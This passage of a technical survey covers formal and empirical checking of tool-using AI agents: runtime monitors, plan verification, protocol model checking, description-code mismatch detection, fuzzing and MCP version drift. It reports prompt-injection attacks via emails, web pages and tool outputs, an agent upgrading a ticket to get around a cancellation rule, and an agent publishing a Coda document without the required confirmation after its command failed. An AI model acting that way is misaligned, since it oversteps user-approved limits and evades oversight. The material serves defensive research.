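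A solver can help a reviewer look for these gaps. For the cancellation rule, the reviewer can have it search for a permitted cancellation more than 24 hours after booking where no exception applies. A result of `sat` would reveal the error. However, someone has to think of that query and derive it from the English rule rather than the formula.

### Rules about the order of calls

A rule about confirmation has to refer to earlier events. Besides G and F, temporal logic has operators that look backwards. If O means "at some earlier point", the rule that the user must confirm every charge is:

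G ∀c ∀m (charge(c, m) ⇒ O confirm(c, m))

Here c is the customer and m is the amount. This run violates the rule:

```text
1  look up Ana's May invoice       result: 5000
2  user confirms charging Ana      amount: 5000
3  create_charge for Ana           amount: 500000
```

The violation happens at step 3 because no earlier confirmation has the amount 500000. A monitor that checks proposed calls before they run can block this one. If the formula left out the amount m, the run would pass, since the user did confirm a charge to Ana.

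The formula also fails to prevent duplicate charges on retries. If the agent charges the correct 5000 twice, both charges satisfy the formula, because one confirmation covers any number of later charges. Preventing the duplicate requires another rule, such as one that allows each confirmation to authorise only one charge.

Rules with F are harder to enforce during a run. For example, the rule G(search ⇒ F cite) in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) requires a citation at some point after every search. This is a liveness property, so AgentLTL checks it only after the run ends. It blocks calls only under rules that a partial run can definitely break. It also gives each run a compliance score between 0 and 1, the weighted share of rules that the run satisfied.

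Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures built from arithmetic tools, with up to 50 required calls. In one setting, the system blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the model sent it again unchanged. This raised compliance for five models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.60 to 0.87. The other two, which already scored well, got slightly worse. A stricter setting ended the run if a model repeatedly broke the same rule, and three models then did worse than with no enforcement. Ending a run partway through a transaction can also do harm, for instance if the agent has charged a card but not yet recorded the order.

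Higher compliance often did not mean more correct answers. With no enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly with an average compliance of 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance of 0.87 but answered only 43% correctly. Training on the compliance score seems to improve both. Elkoussy and Perez used it as the main part of the reward for a 4-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on the benchmark rose from 13% to 57% and compliance from 0.56 to 0.78.

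*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests temporal rules on recorded runs from two security benchmarks. AgentDojo includes attacks that hide instructions for the agent in an email or web page. STAC has 483 attacks made up of calls that look harmless one at a time. Each of the team's five general rules requires an approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting data or sending money. The team used an existing monitor to check the logs against these rules. It reported no violation in a STAC run where an approval came before a deletion, but it did report one in another STAC run where the agent sent data out with no approval anywhere in the log.

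The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs (36 of 123). Most of these false alarms arise because AgentDojo's logs contain only one user message per run, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. The condition "no earlier approval" is therefore always true, and the rules flag every risky action, just as a list of risky tool names would. On the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

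Rules that used more of the data in the log did better. One such rule flags a transfer only if the payee hasn't appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule reduced false alarms on banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. Such a rule depends on the account history being accurate, and attackers can sometimes write to that history.

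Better logs are possible, since 52.5% of the recorded runs in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, contain the user's permission before a call that changes data. Kekatos and colleagues only replayed old logs, so their results don't show what an agent would do after a monitor blocked it.

### Verifying a plan before it runs

A blocked call can leave an agent stuck, perhaps after it has made changes that it can't reverse. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid this by having the model write its plan as a small program and verifying that program before any tool runs. A plan consists of steps with at most one tool call each, and conditions for moving between them.

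In their main example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The model's plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the answer is 24 hours or less. Soteria uses Dafny to verify the plan. It works out what must be true at each step, using the postconditions of earlier calls and the conditions on the path taken. For every call, it then has to prove:

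(what is known at this step) ⇒ (the tool's precondition)

Dafny also checks that every step is reachable and that the plan can't get stuck. The reachability check guards against worthless proofs, such as those produced by a contradictory precondition.

The last check concerns policy. The airline requires the agent, before cancelling a trip, to confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. Soteria adds a log of calls to the version of the plan that Dafny verifies, and requires every cancellation in the log to have an earlier successful check on the same reservation. The plan above cancels without this check, so verification fails. The model receives an error identifying the rule, then tries again. Because Dafny covers every path to the end of the plan, Soteria can also enforce "eventually" rules before the plan runs, such as reading a file back after writing it, provided the agent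 follows the plan.

In the default mode, the agent can depart from its plan, so Soteria also runs a monitor that checks the precondition and the policy before each call and the postcondition after it. If a postcondition fails, the run ends, because the proof relied on a contract that was false.

He et al. tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. Soteria had no rule violations in the main tests. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternative. On Toolathlon, which was much harder, the rates were 18.6% for Soteria and 11.6% for the best alternative.

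They also added the components one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 | 44% | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 24 | 46% | 32% |
| With reusable, pre-verified sub-plans | 12 | 22 | 50% | 38% |
| With the monitor | 0 | 0 | 60% | 62% |

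Verification alone removed few violations, and the monitor removed the rest. The plans still seem to help agents recover after being blocked. AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor without plans, reached 50% and 36% success with the same two models, but let some violations through.

Soteria's advantage in success rate is less certain than these single runs suggest. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a budget of three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also cost about four times as much per airline task as the same model without guardrails.

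The perfect compliance record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used for scoring. If a rule were mistranslated, the monitor would enforce the wrong formula and the score would still be 100%. They found and corrected mistranslated rules while auditing their results, and there may be more.

In one run without guardrails, an agent upgraded a ticket to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. However, their published eligibility formula requires only that an earlier lookup show business class or another valid ground. An agent could therefore upgrade the ticket, look it up again, confirm that the customer hasn't flown and then cancel, while satisfying both cancellation formulas.

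### Model checking the protocol

All of these checks assume that the protocol between host and server is correct, but engineers can model the protocol too. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) models it in TLA+, a language for describing a system by its initial states, possible steps and the invariants it should keep. TLA+ has its own model checker, TLC.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up from June, models the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and four others, including the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), which agents use to delegate tasks to each other. The models track state such as sessions, credentials and permissions. Their steps include normal protocol actions, accidents such as an expiring credential, and attacks such as planting instructions in a tool's output. The MCP model is based on 37 clauses from the protocol's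 documentation and is limited to three sessions, three tools and eight messages, with at most 12 operations per run.

One of the invariants requires a server to revoke a session's credential when the session closes:

session closed ⇒ credential revoked

TLC found a short run that breaks the invariant without an attacker. A session opens and closes, but the credential stays valid. The documentation only recommended limiting how long credentials last, so this is a gap in the protocol rather than a breach of it. MCP removed sessions a month later, so the invariant would need restating for the current version. In A2A, TLC found that an agent could pass on more authority than it had received.

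Running 11 checks on each of five protocols produced 35 failures and 10 passes, and the check didn't apply in the other 10 cases. Every protocol failed the checks on credentials, user consent, audit records and safe defaults. Many of the invariants are requirements that Zheng and colleagues proposed and the protocols never guaranteed, so not all of the failures are bugs.

The researchers then turned the counterexamples into tests of real software, and count 12 of the 35 failures as confirmed. Their detailed results list some further confirmations for two of the protocols, so the true number may be higher. In the clearest case, five texts with planted instructions passed through the official software kit unchanged, a direct breach of MCP's documentation, which requires servers to sanitize tool outputs. A failure involving MCP's session handling did not reproduce because the underlying HTTP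 layer compensated for the gap.

Zheng and colleagues found more problems when they modelled two protocols, or two servers, working together. Across eight such combinations, 30 of 43 security requirements failed. In one case, an instruction planted in an MCP tool's output crosses into A2A and leads an agent to delegate too much authority. Most of these results apply only to the models, because many of the combinations have no production software to test.

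Zheng and Zhang point out that a counterexample found with a small bound, such as three sessions, is valid, but a pass with three sessions doesn't rule out a failure with four. Replaying counterexamples is a similarly limited check on translation. If the model allows something that the real software prevents, the replay fails and somebody can investigate. But if the model forbids something that the software allows, TLC finds no counterexample to replay.

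## Whether a tool's definition matches its code

Schemas, contracts and temporal rules give a checker something exact to compare with the code. But most of the information a model gets about a tool is in English, and MCP has no mechanism for checking that it is true.

In June, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, gave this problem an exact definition. They treat a tool as a pair: D, the definition that the model sees, and C, the code. Φ stands for the tool's function, meaning the job it does, and Ψ for the set of effects it has on its environment. Each has a claimed version, taken from D, and an actual version, taken from C. The tool is inconsistent if

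Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

A tool's definition is inconsistent with its code if the claimed function differs from the actual one, or if the code has an effect that the definition doesn't disclose. Tool-definition alignment means that neither is true. Among the faulty versions of `create_charge`, the one that only places a hold is inconsistent in function, and the one that also emails Ana a receipt is inconsistent in effects.

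### Equality for function, inclusion for effects

A model uses a tool's description to decide whether to call it. If the code does less than the description claims, the model picks the tool for jobs it can't do, and if the code does more, a call can set off work that nobody asked for.

Disclosed effects are more like a warning of what a call may do. If the definition of `create_charge` lists an emailed receipt as a possible effect, and the handler skips the receipt for small charges, no harm follows. Requiring disclosed effects to equal actual effects would also be impractical because effects vary from call to call. For example, a tool that may overwrite a file does so only when the file already exists.

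Inclusion does not rule out excessive warnings. A description that ends with "may change anything" discloses every possible effect, so it passes for any code but gives the model no information about which effects to expect.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the types of inconsistency with variations on a file search:

| Description | What the code does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "Search local files by name." | Searches local files and cloud storage | Undeclared function |
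| "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches local files only | Overclaimed function |
| "Search local files by name." | Deletes the named file | Wrong function |
| "Process local files." | Searches local files by name | Ambiguous function |
| "Search local files by name." | Indexes the whole disk, then searches | Undeclared resource use |
| "Search local files by name." | Gives everyone full access to the search folder, then searches | Undeclared change of state |
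| "Search local files by name." | Searches, then uploads the query | Undeclared data leak |

The direction of the inclusion matters in the upload example. If the description mentioned an upload that the code never made, the tool would still be consistent if the upload was only a side effect, but would have an overclaimed function if the upload was the reason for calling it. The verdict can therefore depend on whether someone classifies a behaviour as a function or an effect, and the definition doesn't specify which it is. The cloud search is another borderline case, because it also sends the query off the machine. Shi and colleagues allow a tool to have both kinds of inconsistency and count it under the main one.

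The description "Process local files" doesn't pick out a single function, so there is no Φ_claim to compare with Φ_act. Shi and colleagues therefore count the tool as inconsistent, even though nothing in the code contradicts the description. It seems right to count vagueness as a fault, as long as the developer knows that the description needs fixing and the code may be fine. If a vague description were instead treated as a set of permitted functions, and any tool whose function was in the set passed, developers could avoid every finding by writing vaguely, and the model still wouldn't know whether a call might delete something.

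Many tool descriptions are terse. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers and found that 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function. However, 77% of the tools gave some constraints in their parameter descriptions, so the model has more information than the 65% figure suggests.

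### Logging and caching

The definition is far too strict if taken literally, because log lines, cached replies and temporary files are all effects, and hardly any description lists them.

In practice, Shi and colleagues don't require a tool's description to cover everything its code does. Their checker, DCIChecker, doesn't follow calls into Python's logging library. Resource use counts only above a threshold, whose value their definition leaves open. The checker also uses a prompt to check whether an alleged mismatch is just a "trivial nitpick". Still, they count one real document reader as inconsistent because it saves intermediate files that its description doesn't mention. Some developers would call that an implementation detail, but Shi and colleagues reply that the files can pile up over repeated calls.

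A cleaner solution would be to agree in advance on a set R of effects that callers care about, and to require only that

(Ψ_act ∩ R) ⊆ Ψ_claim

For a payment tool, R might include charges, messages to people, data sent to third parties and changes to the user's files. It could leave out ordinary log lines, depending on what they contain and where they are sent. A log line containing Ana's card number matters, and Python's logging library can send records to another machine. Whether caching matters also depends on what is cached. A cached street map is harmless, but an agent that reads a cached balance might charge Ana for an invoice she has already paid.

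### How DCIChecker works

DCIChecker compares descriptions with code in five steps:

1. It searches a server's source code for tools, which developers can register in several ways, and extracts each tool's name, schema, description and entry function.
2. It assembles a code bundle. This contains the entry function, the project's own helper functions up to a depth of three, and a list of sensitive calls, such as those that use the network, write files or read environment variables. Where an argument is a constant, such as a web address, the list includes it.
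3. A direct prompt gives a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the description and the bundle and asks whether they are consistent.
4. A reverse prompt gives the same model the same material and asks whether they are inconsistent.
5. If the two answers differ, even just on the type of inconsistency, an arbitration prompt shows the model both explanations and asks for a final verdict.

If a `create_charge` handler calls a helper function that emails a receipt, the bundle would include the helper and probably list the email call as sensitive. The direct prompt might still lead the model to pass the tool, because the handler makes the charge as described. The reverse prompt would make the model more likely to detect the emailed receipt.

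The two prompts produce very different results. Shi and colleagues tested them on 400 real tools they had labelled by hand. Precision is the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the checker flags.

| Prompts used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

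The 97.5% recall is too high because Shi and colleagues sampled 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, whereas in the full collection it passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. Hand labelling revealed 8 wrong flags and 5 missed inconsistencies. Five misses among 200 passed tools is 2.5%, which would come to about 380 misses among the 15,123 tools that passed in the full collection. With roughly 1,830 correct flags, that gives a recall of about 83%. Because this estimate is based on only five misses, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%.

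The checker does worst on ambiguous descriptions. In a test with 40 artificial inconsistencies of each type, it caught 26 of the ambiguous ones and at least 38 of every other type.

### How common mismatches are

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. However, 2,170 tools had no description to compare with the code. Of the 17,030 tools the checker could assess, it flagged 11.2%, and correcting for its estimated errors raises that rate to about 13%.

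Flagged tools appeared on 775 servers (35%), but 183 of those servers had 60% of the flagged tools. Tools on the same server tend to have the same type of fault, perhaps because the same people wrote them from the same template.

Overclaimed function was the most common type, at 35% of cases, and undeclared effects made up 25%. Some cases look like carelessness, such as a weather-forecast description attached to a function that looks up exchange rates. Others are more worrying:

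- According to its description, a trading tool asks the user for approval before it submits an order. The code submits the order directly.
- A tool for converting "local" PDF files uploads them to an outside service.
- A tool that is supposed to echo a message also returns a secret key from the server's environment.

Any of these could be deliberate, but an honest developer could also cause them by describing a planned feature or by changing the code and forgetting to update the description.

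*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had earlier graded how well descriptions matched code on 10,240 servers, using a program called MCPDiff. MCPDiff mostly looked for behaviour that descriptions leave out, so it is weak at catching descriptions that claim more than the code does. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt it from the published method, their version caught 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in their labelled set, while DCIChecker caught 192. The comparison somewhat favours DCIChecker because its output determined half of the labelled set.

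### Why a language model's verdict is not a proof

DCIChecker's verdicts are still good evidence. A flag means there is roughly a 96% chance of a real mismatch, and a pass lowers the chance of a mismatch from about 13% to 2.5%. A marketplace could use these verdicts to decide which tools to review by hand.

But the verdict depends on how the prompt is worded. Given the same code, the same model found fewer than half of the inconsistencies with one prompt and all of them with the other. Turning off random sampling, as Shi and colleagues did, makes the answers more repeatable but not more accurate. And because one model answers all three prompts, agreement between them may only mean that it makes the same mistake each time.

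The bundle also doesn't give the model all the code. Of the calls at the bundle's depth limit, 43% go to outside libraries, whose behaviour the model has to recall or infer. A hostile developer could write misleading function names and comments to influence the verdict.

A flag is more useful than a pass because its explanation refers to particular code, which a person can look up. A pass comes with nothing similar to check, unlike a formal proof, which anyone can recheck step by step.

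### Fuzzing a tool against its documentation

Another option is to run the tool. Fuzzing feeds a program many generated inputs to see what goes wrong. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents' tools, using requests a user might plausibly make as the inputs.

ToolFuzz looks for crashes first. It generates arguments until the tool fails, then gives a language model only the tool's documentation and prompts it to call the tool with those arguments. If the model refuses, the arguments probably conflict with the documentation, and ToolFuzz drops them. Otherwise, a language model writes a user request that would lead to such a call, and ToolFuzz gives the request to a real agent to see whether the tool crashes again. In one example, a request with a long list of addresses crashes a map search because the tool rejects queries of 100 characters or more, a limit its description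 doesn't mention.

ToolFuzz looks for wrong answers by wording the same request in several ways. The map search returned nothing for grocery stores, food markets and grocery markets near San Jose, but returned ten results for supermarkets. The results differed because the code sends queries containing a few particular words, including "supermarket", to a search of buildings, and all other queries to a search of natural features. ToolFuzz reports a problem only if the agent's calls differ, the tool's outputs differ and a language model rates the answer implausible.

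Milev and colleagues tested 32 public tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and some tools they wrote themselves. The crash reports had no false positives, because a crash can be observed directly. A manual check of the 1,156 reports of wrong answers confirmed 622 and rejected 534 (46%). The agents ran on GPT-4o and its smaller version, and current models would probably produce fewer false reports.

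The confirmed reports helped improve documentation. A tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers, returned a paper from 2024 when asked for papers from 2020, because its documentation left out the syntax for dates. Adding the syntax fixed the problem. In a separate test, a language model rewrote the description of a terminal tool using the failures ToolFuzz had found. The agent's success rate on file tasks rose from 22% to 30%, compared with 25% after a rewrite without those failures.

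ToolFuzz checks only answers and crashes, so it would miss the extra receipt from `create_charge`. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built SEFZ, a fuzzer that also records effects. They used it to test agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when needed. SEFZ turns each safety rule in a skill into a forbidden pattern in the record of a run. If the rule is that deletions need confirmation, the pattern is a path from the user's request to a destructive action with no confirmation in between. SEFZ then varies ordinary requests, runs each several times and favours those that come closest to the pattern.

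It found violations in 120 of 402 skills (30%). The instructions in one skill, for the document editor Coda, are to publish documents with a command that includes a confirmation flag, but the program supplied with the skill has no such command. When the agent's call failed, the agent sent a request directly to Coda's servers and published the document without confirmation.

Once SEFZ has the pattern and the labelled record, it uses an ordinary graph search, not a language model, to decide whether the run broke the rule. The translation from English to pattern can still be wrong, as it was for the airline's cancellation rule. Fuzzing also cannot prove that a tool matches its documentation, because an untested input might still fail.

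### Held-out conformance suites

A conformance suite is a fixed set of inputs with known correct outputs. It is held out if whoever wrote the tool never saw it. For `create_charge`, one test could send 5000 and `usd` to a copy of the system with a dummy ledger and check that the ledger gains a charge of $50.00. That would catch a handler that treats cents as dollars.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) used such suites to test tools that agents had written for themselves. The agents, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, worked through sequences of data and numerical tasks and could save new tools for later use. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran all 222 tools, each on 10 to 22 inputs the agent had never seen, and 215 of the tools (97%) got every answer wrong. The tools usually didn't crash, so an agent using one would have had little warning.

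Handwritten programs passed all 16 suites, which shows that the suites could be passed. A record validator written by one of the agents also passed every test in three separate runs. Checking the suites against the handwritten programs exposed two tests that no program could have passed. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repaired them, which changed none of the agents' scores.

The agents completed only about a third of their tasks, so many of the tools had probably never worked at all, rather than working once and then failing on new inputs. A smaller trial with a Sonnet model has a clearer example of a tool that worked and then failed. An agent completed 95% of the tasks in a session using a decoder it had written, and the decoder then failed every unseen test of correctness.

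A perfect score is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests. If a tool fails on a fraction p of realistic inputs, and the tests are a random sample of those inputs, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 11 tests, the median in this study, a tool that fails 24% of the time has a 5% chance of a perfect score. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 tests. A good tester does better than random sampling by choosing awkward cases, such as yen, but the improvement is hard to quantify.

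### Computing a tool's effects

DCIChecker, fuzzers and conformance suites all look for differences between what a developer wrote about a tool and what it does. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which the build process works out what each tool can do, so there is no need to rely on the developer's account of the tool's effects.

The system is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A tool's code can reach the outside world only through effect classes, such as those for reading files, writing files and using the network. Each operation also needs a capability token, a value that grants limited access, for example to certain folders or web hosts. The system creates tokens only for what a person has allowed the agent to do. A tool that tries to write a file without using the file-writing class doesn't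 compile.

From the classes a tool uses, L3M computes one of four tiers:

- Jail: the tool changes nothing.
- Tame: the system can restore what was there before.
- Feral: the system can restore the agent's own state, but others may have seen the change.
- Wild: the system can't undo the effect.

A tool gets the tier of the least reversible class it uses, with one exception. If tokens limit every class it uses, the tool counts as at most tame, because a person has already approved how far it can reach. By default, the agent can use tame tools freely, while a second model and sometimes a person review wild ones. The system won't start if a developer labels a tool as more reversible than its computed tier.

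In the notation of Shi and colleagues, L3M replaces Ψ_claim with an upper bound derived from the code, so the bound includes Ψ_act by construction. This is much stronger than a hint such as `readOnlyHint`, which a developer simply asserts. Eisenach and colleagues proved in Lean that, under the default settings, a tool always gets a review if its effects are irreversible and no token limits them. Other parts of the guarantee rest on trust or ordinary checks. An automatic build check, rather than a proof, prevents developers from forging tokens. People assign each class its level of reversibility, with supporting evidence, and everyone has to trust the compiler and the small amount of code that interacts with the operating system.

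The computed bound is also coarse. Suppose `create_charge` used only the network class, with a token for the payment processor's address. L3M would rate it tame and let the agent charge Ana without a review, even though restoring a file would not undo the charge. L3M would not distinguish between a refund, a charge of 50 dollars and a charge of 5,000. If the handler contacted a separate email service to send the receipt, L3M would block it unless the token also covered that service. If the processor sent the receipt itself, L3M could not detect that.

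In L3M, nothing checks the function half of the definition, because a tool's description is still ordinary text. A program that only reads files can't delete them, whatever its description, but it can return the wrong ones.

### What static analysis can settle

Even a better program could not always determine whether an English description matches a tool's code, because the question often has no exact meaning. One of the tools that DCIChecker flagged is supposed to execute database queries "safely", yet it runs any query it receives and saves the changes. Most people would call that a mismatch. But if the tool blocked deletions and allowed updates, nobody could say whether it was safe without first deciding what "safely" covers.

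Replacing the English with an exact specification makes the question meaningful but not decidable. Even a simple property such as "writes no files" is undecidable in general. Take any program P that doesn't touch files, and put it in a handler:

```python
def handler(args):
    run(P)
    write_file("done.txt")
```

The handler writes a file exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes, so none can decide, for every such handler, whether it writes a file. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, including whether it computes the function in a given specification. Engineers can still prove that a particular handler meets a particular contract, as with the invoice check.

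Static analysis, which examines code without running it, avoids this problem by checking whether the handler contains any means of writing a file, rather than whether it will write one. A handler with no such means can't write files. The handler in the example above has one, so the analysis reports that it may write a file, even if P never finishes and the last line never runs. The analysis will therefore reject some harmless tools, but if it is sound, it will never approve one that writes files.

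Several useful claims have this form:

- The tool writes no files.
- It makes no network connections, or contacts only the hosts on a fixed list.
- It starts no other programs.
- It never reads the environment variables where servers often keep their secret keys.

All of these claims concern what a tool doesn't do, and the inclusion test for effects needs claims of this kind. Static analysis can't as easily show that `create_charge` charges the right amount, which takes a contract and a proof, or that a search returns relevant results, which would first need an exact definition of relevance.

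Even the easier claims require the analysis to account for all the code that might run. That is feasible in L3M, where the language and the build rules limit what code can run. It is much harder in Python, where a program can build new code as text and execute it, or pass the work to another program. Among the 7,562 sensitive calls that DCIChecker found, 709 did one or the other. An analysis that can't determine what such a call does has to assume that the tool might do anything. Users can enforce the claim without analysing the code by putting the server in a sandbox that blocks file writes and network access, but only if they run the server themselves.

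## When a tool changes after the model has formed the call

DCIChecker, fuzzers and static analysis compare one version of a definition with one version of the code. But an agent reads a definition before its call runs, sometimes long before if a user has to approve the call. If the server changes in between, the call can run on code that the definition doesn't describe.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) calls this failure schema-epoch drift. A schema epoch consists of a tool's definition, the code behind it, and anything else that affects what the code does, such as its configuration. Drift occurs when a model forms a call under one epoch and the call runs under another, where the same arguments have a different effect on security.

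Alignment therefore needs two times, t₁ when the model reads the definition and t₂ when the handler runs. The condition on effects from the previous section becomes:

Ψ_act(t₂) ⊆ Ψ_claim(t₁)

Even if two releases of a server each match their own definition, this condition can fail when the model forms a call from one release's definition and the other release executes it.

### How a private repository becomes public

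GitHub's MCP server has a `create_repository` tool with an optional field, `private`. In June, the developers changed what happens when a caller leaves the field out. Version 1.3.0 creates a public repository, and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. The failure goes like this:

1. The host lists the tools of a server running 1.4.0, so the model learns that repositories are private by default.
2. A user asks for a private repository. The model sends only a name, `{"name": "project-x"}`, which is correct.
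3. The host holds the call until the user approves it.
4. Meanwhile the operator goes back to 1.3.0, or a load balancer picks a copy of the server that still runs it.
5. Version 1.3.0 accepts the call, which is valid under both schemas, and asks GitHub for a public repository.

The arguments are byte-for-byte identical from step 2 to step 5, so neither validation nor the user's approval can catch the problem.

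Kim and Kang reproduced this with unmodified copies of both releases, recording the requests to GitHub rather than creating repositories. They put two old and two new copies behind a load balancer that chose at random. Whenever a call formed from the new definition reached an old copy, that copy requested a public repository. In another test, an operator rolled every copy back to 1.3.0 while calls were waiting, and all of those calls produced requests for public repositories. Calls that included `"private": true` produced requests for private repositories on both versions.

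A call formed under 1.3.0 and run on 1.4.0 would create a private repository instead of a public one, which is a nuisance but exposes nothing. The reverse would expose a repository meant to be private. It requires a rollback or a half-finished upgrade, but both are routine, and an attacker who controls routing could also cause one on purpose.

Microsoft's Azure server had a similar change. Its beta.31 release always turned public network access on, whereas beta.32 added an option for it, off by default. Kim and Kang confirmed the difference with 30 pairs of requests. Setting the option explicitly doesn't help here, because the code in beta.31 doesn't use it.

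They also tested whether a real agent would keep an outdated call. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol with the permission system of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and gave it an artificial tool with an optional recipient. The model left the recipient out, which was safe according to the definition. While the call waited for permission, the server changed the default and sent a notice that its tools had changed. The agent software kept the old arguments, and all 12 held calls ran with the new default. Because the test used only one artificial tool, it shows that the failure can happen in a current product but not how often it does.

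### When only the handler changes

In the GitHub and Azure cases the definition changed along with the code, so a host that compared definitions could have noticed. Kim and Kang found three other cases where the relevant definition stayed identical:

- **A Git server.** The 2025.12.18 release of the protocol's reference Git server rejects a certain argument. The 2025.11.25 release passes the same argument to Git as a command-line option, and the call writes a file.
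- **A database server.** In read-only mode, DBHub 0.22.6 refuses a certain call that changes the database. Version 0.22.2 makes the change, although it is also in read-only mode.
- **A task list.** A model asked OpenClaw for the tasks in an empty session. After a reconnection, the call reached a different session and returned a task from there.

Each case gave the same results in all of its three to five repetitions. In the first two cases, the newer release fixes a security hole, so a call that moves back to the older release reopens it. The third case depends on which session the call reaches rather than on a change to the tool's rules.

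Comparing definitions can't detect any of these changes, because the definitions stay the same. Listing the tools again just before the call wouldn't help either.

### What the July revision ties a call to

The 2026-07-28 revision of MCP does not fix the problem, because a `tools/call` request still identifies the tool only by name. The request includes the arguments and the MCP version, but no version or hash of the tool definition that the model read. According to Model Context Protocol, servers should now identify themselves in every result, but by the time a result arrives, the repository already exists.

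The revision helps clients keep their tool lists current. Every list now comes with a time limit for reuse, but Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes this limit as a hint, and a server may change its tools before the limit expires. A server can also notify subscribed clients of a change, which immediately invalidates their saved lists. However, updating the list doesn't affect a call that the model has already formed.

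Other parts of the revision probably make drift easier. Because Model Context Protocol removed sessions, any copy of a server can receive any request, so during an upgrade a client may get the tool list from a new copy and send the call to an old one. When a tool call requires the user's confirmation, the client's second request can also reach a copy running a different release.

A call has one narrow link to a schema. A server can mark certain arguments for the client to copy into HTTP headers, where a load balancer can read them. If the headers are missing or wrong, the server rejects the request, and Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* advises the client to list the tools again and retry the original request with the right headers. This catches changes to the set of arguments that need headers. However, the client resends the old arguments without running the model again, so if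 a default changed in the same release, the call runs with the new default.

The proposal SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool. A digest, or hash, is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if any of the data changes. The proposal was still open in May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and it isn't among the changes listed for the July revision.

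### Formation-consistent dispatch

Kim and Kang's solution is formation-consistent dispatch. The host records which release of a tool the model formed its call for, and a gateway in front of the server allows only that release, or one replacement chosen in advance, to run the call. It works in five steps:

1. **Register each release.** The operator signs a record of the release's definition, program, configuration and feature flags. For supported tools, an analyser reads the source code and produces an effect summary, a set of rules that give the effects of a call from its arguments. For GitHub 1.4.0, one rule is that a missing `private` field leads to a private repository. For 1.3.0, it leads to a public one.
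2. **Record the call.** When the model forms a call, the host saves the arguments, the definitions that the model saw and the identity of the release behind them, called the source. It also writes a contract for this one call, such as "create project-x in this account, no more visible than private".
3. **Capture a successor.** The host may add one other release to the record. A verifier applies that release's effect summary to the actual arguments and accepts it only if every effect fits the contract.
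4. **Admit the call.** When the call arrives, the gateway checks the record and reserves a release in a single database transaction, so a shutdown can't slip in between the check and the reservation. It uses the source if it can. It turns to the successor only after the source has fully retired, with no calls still running and none whose outcome is unknown.
5. **Check again before the effect.** A guard next to the code that produces the effect confirms that the program and configuration are the ones the gateway admitted. This catches a change of route after step 4.

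The central rule is that nobody can add a release to an existing call's record. Let A₀ be the set of releases in that record, which contains the source s and at most one successor, and let A(t) be the set still allowed to run the call at time t. Then:

- t₂ ≥ t₁ ⇒ A(t₂) ⊆ A(t₁) ⊆ A₀
- release e causes the effect at time t ⇒ e ∈ A(t)
- release e causes the effect at time t and e ≠ s ⇒ s has fully retired by time t

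Under the first line, authority over a call can only shrink, so an operator can revoke the successor but can't replace it with a newer one. The three lines don't, in general, prevent retries from duplicating effects. Kim and Kang leave that to a separate policy.

Whether the successor does what the user approved depends on a second condition:

actual effects ⊆ effect summary ⊆ contract

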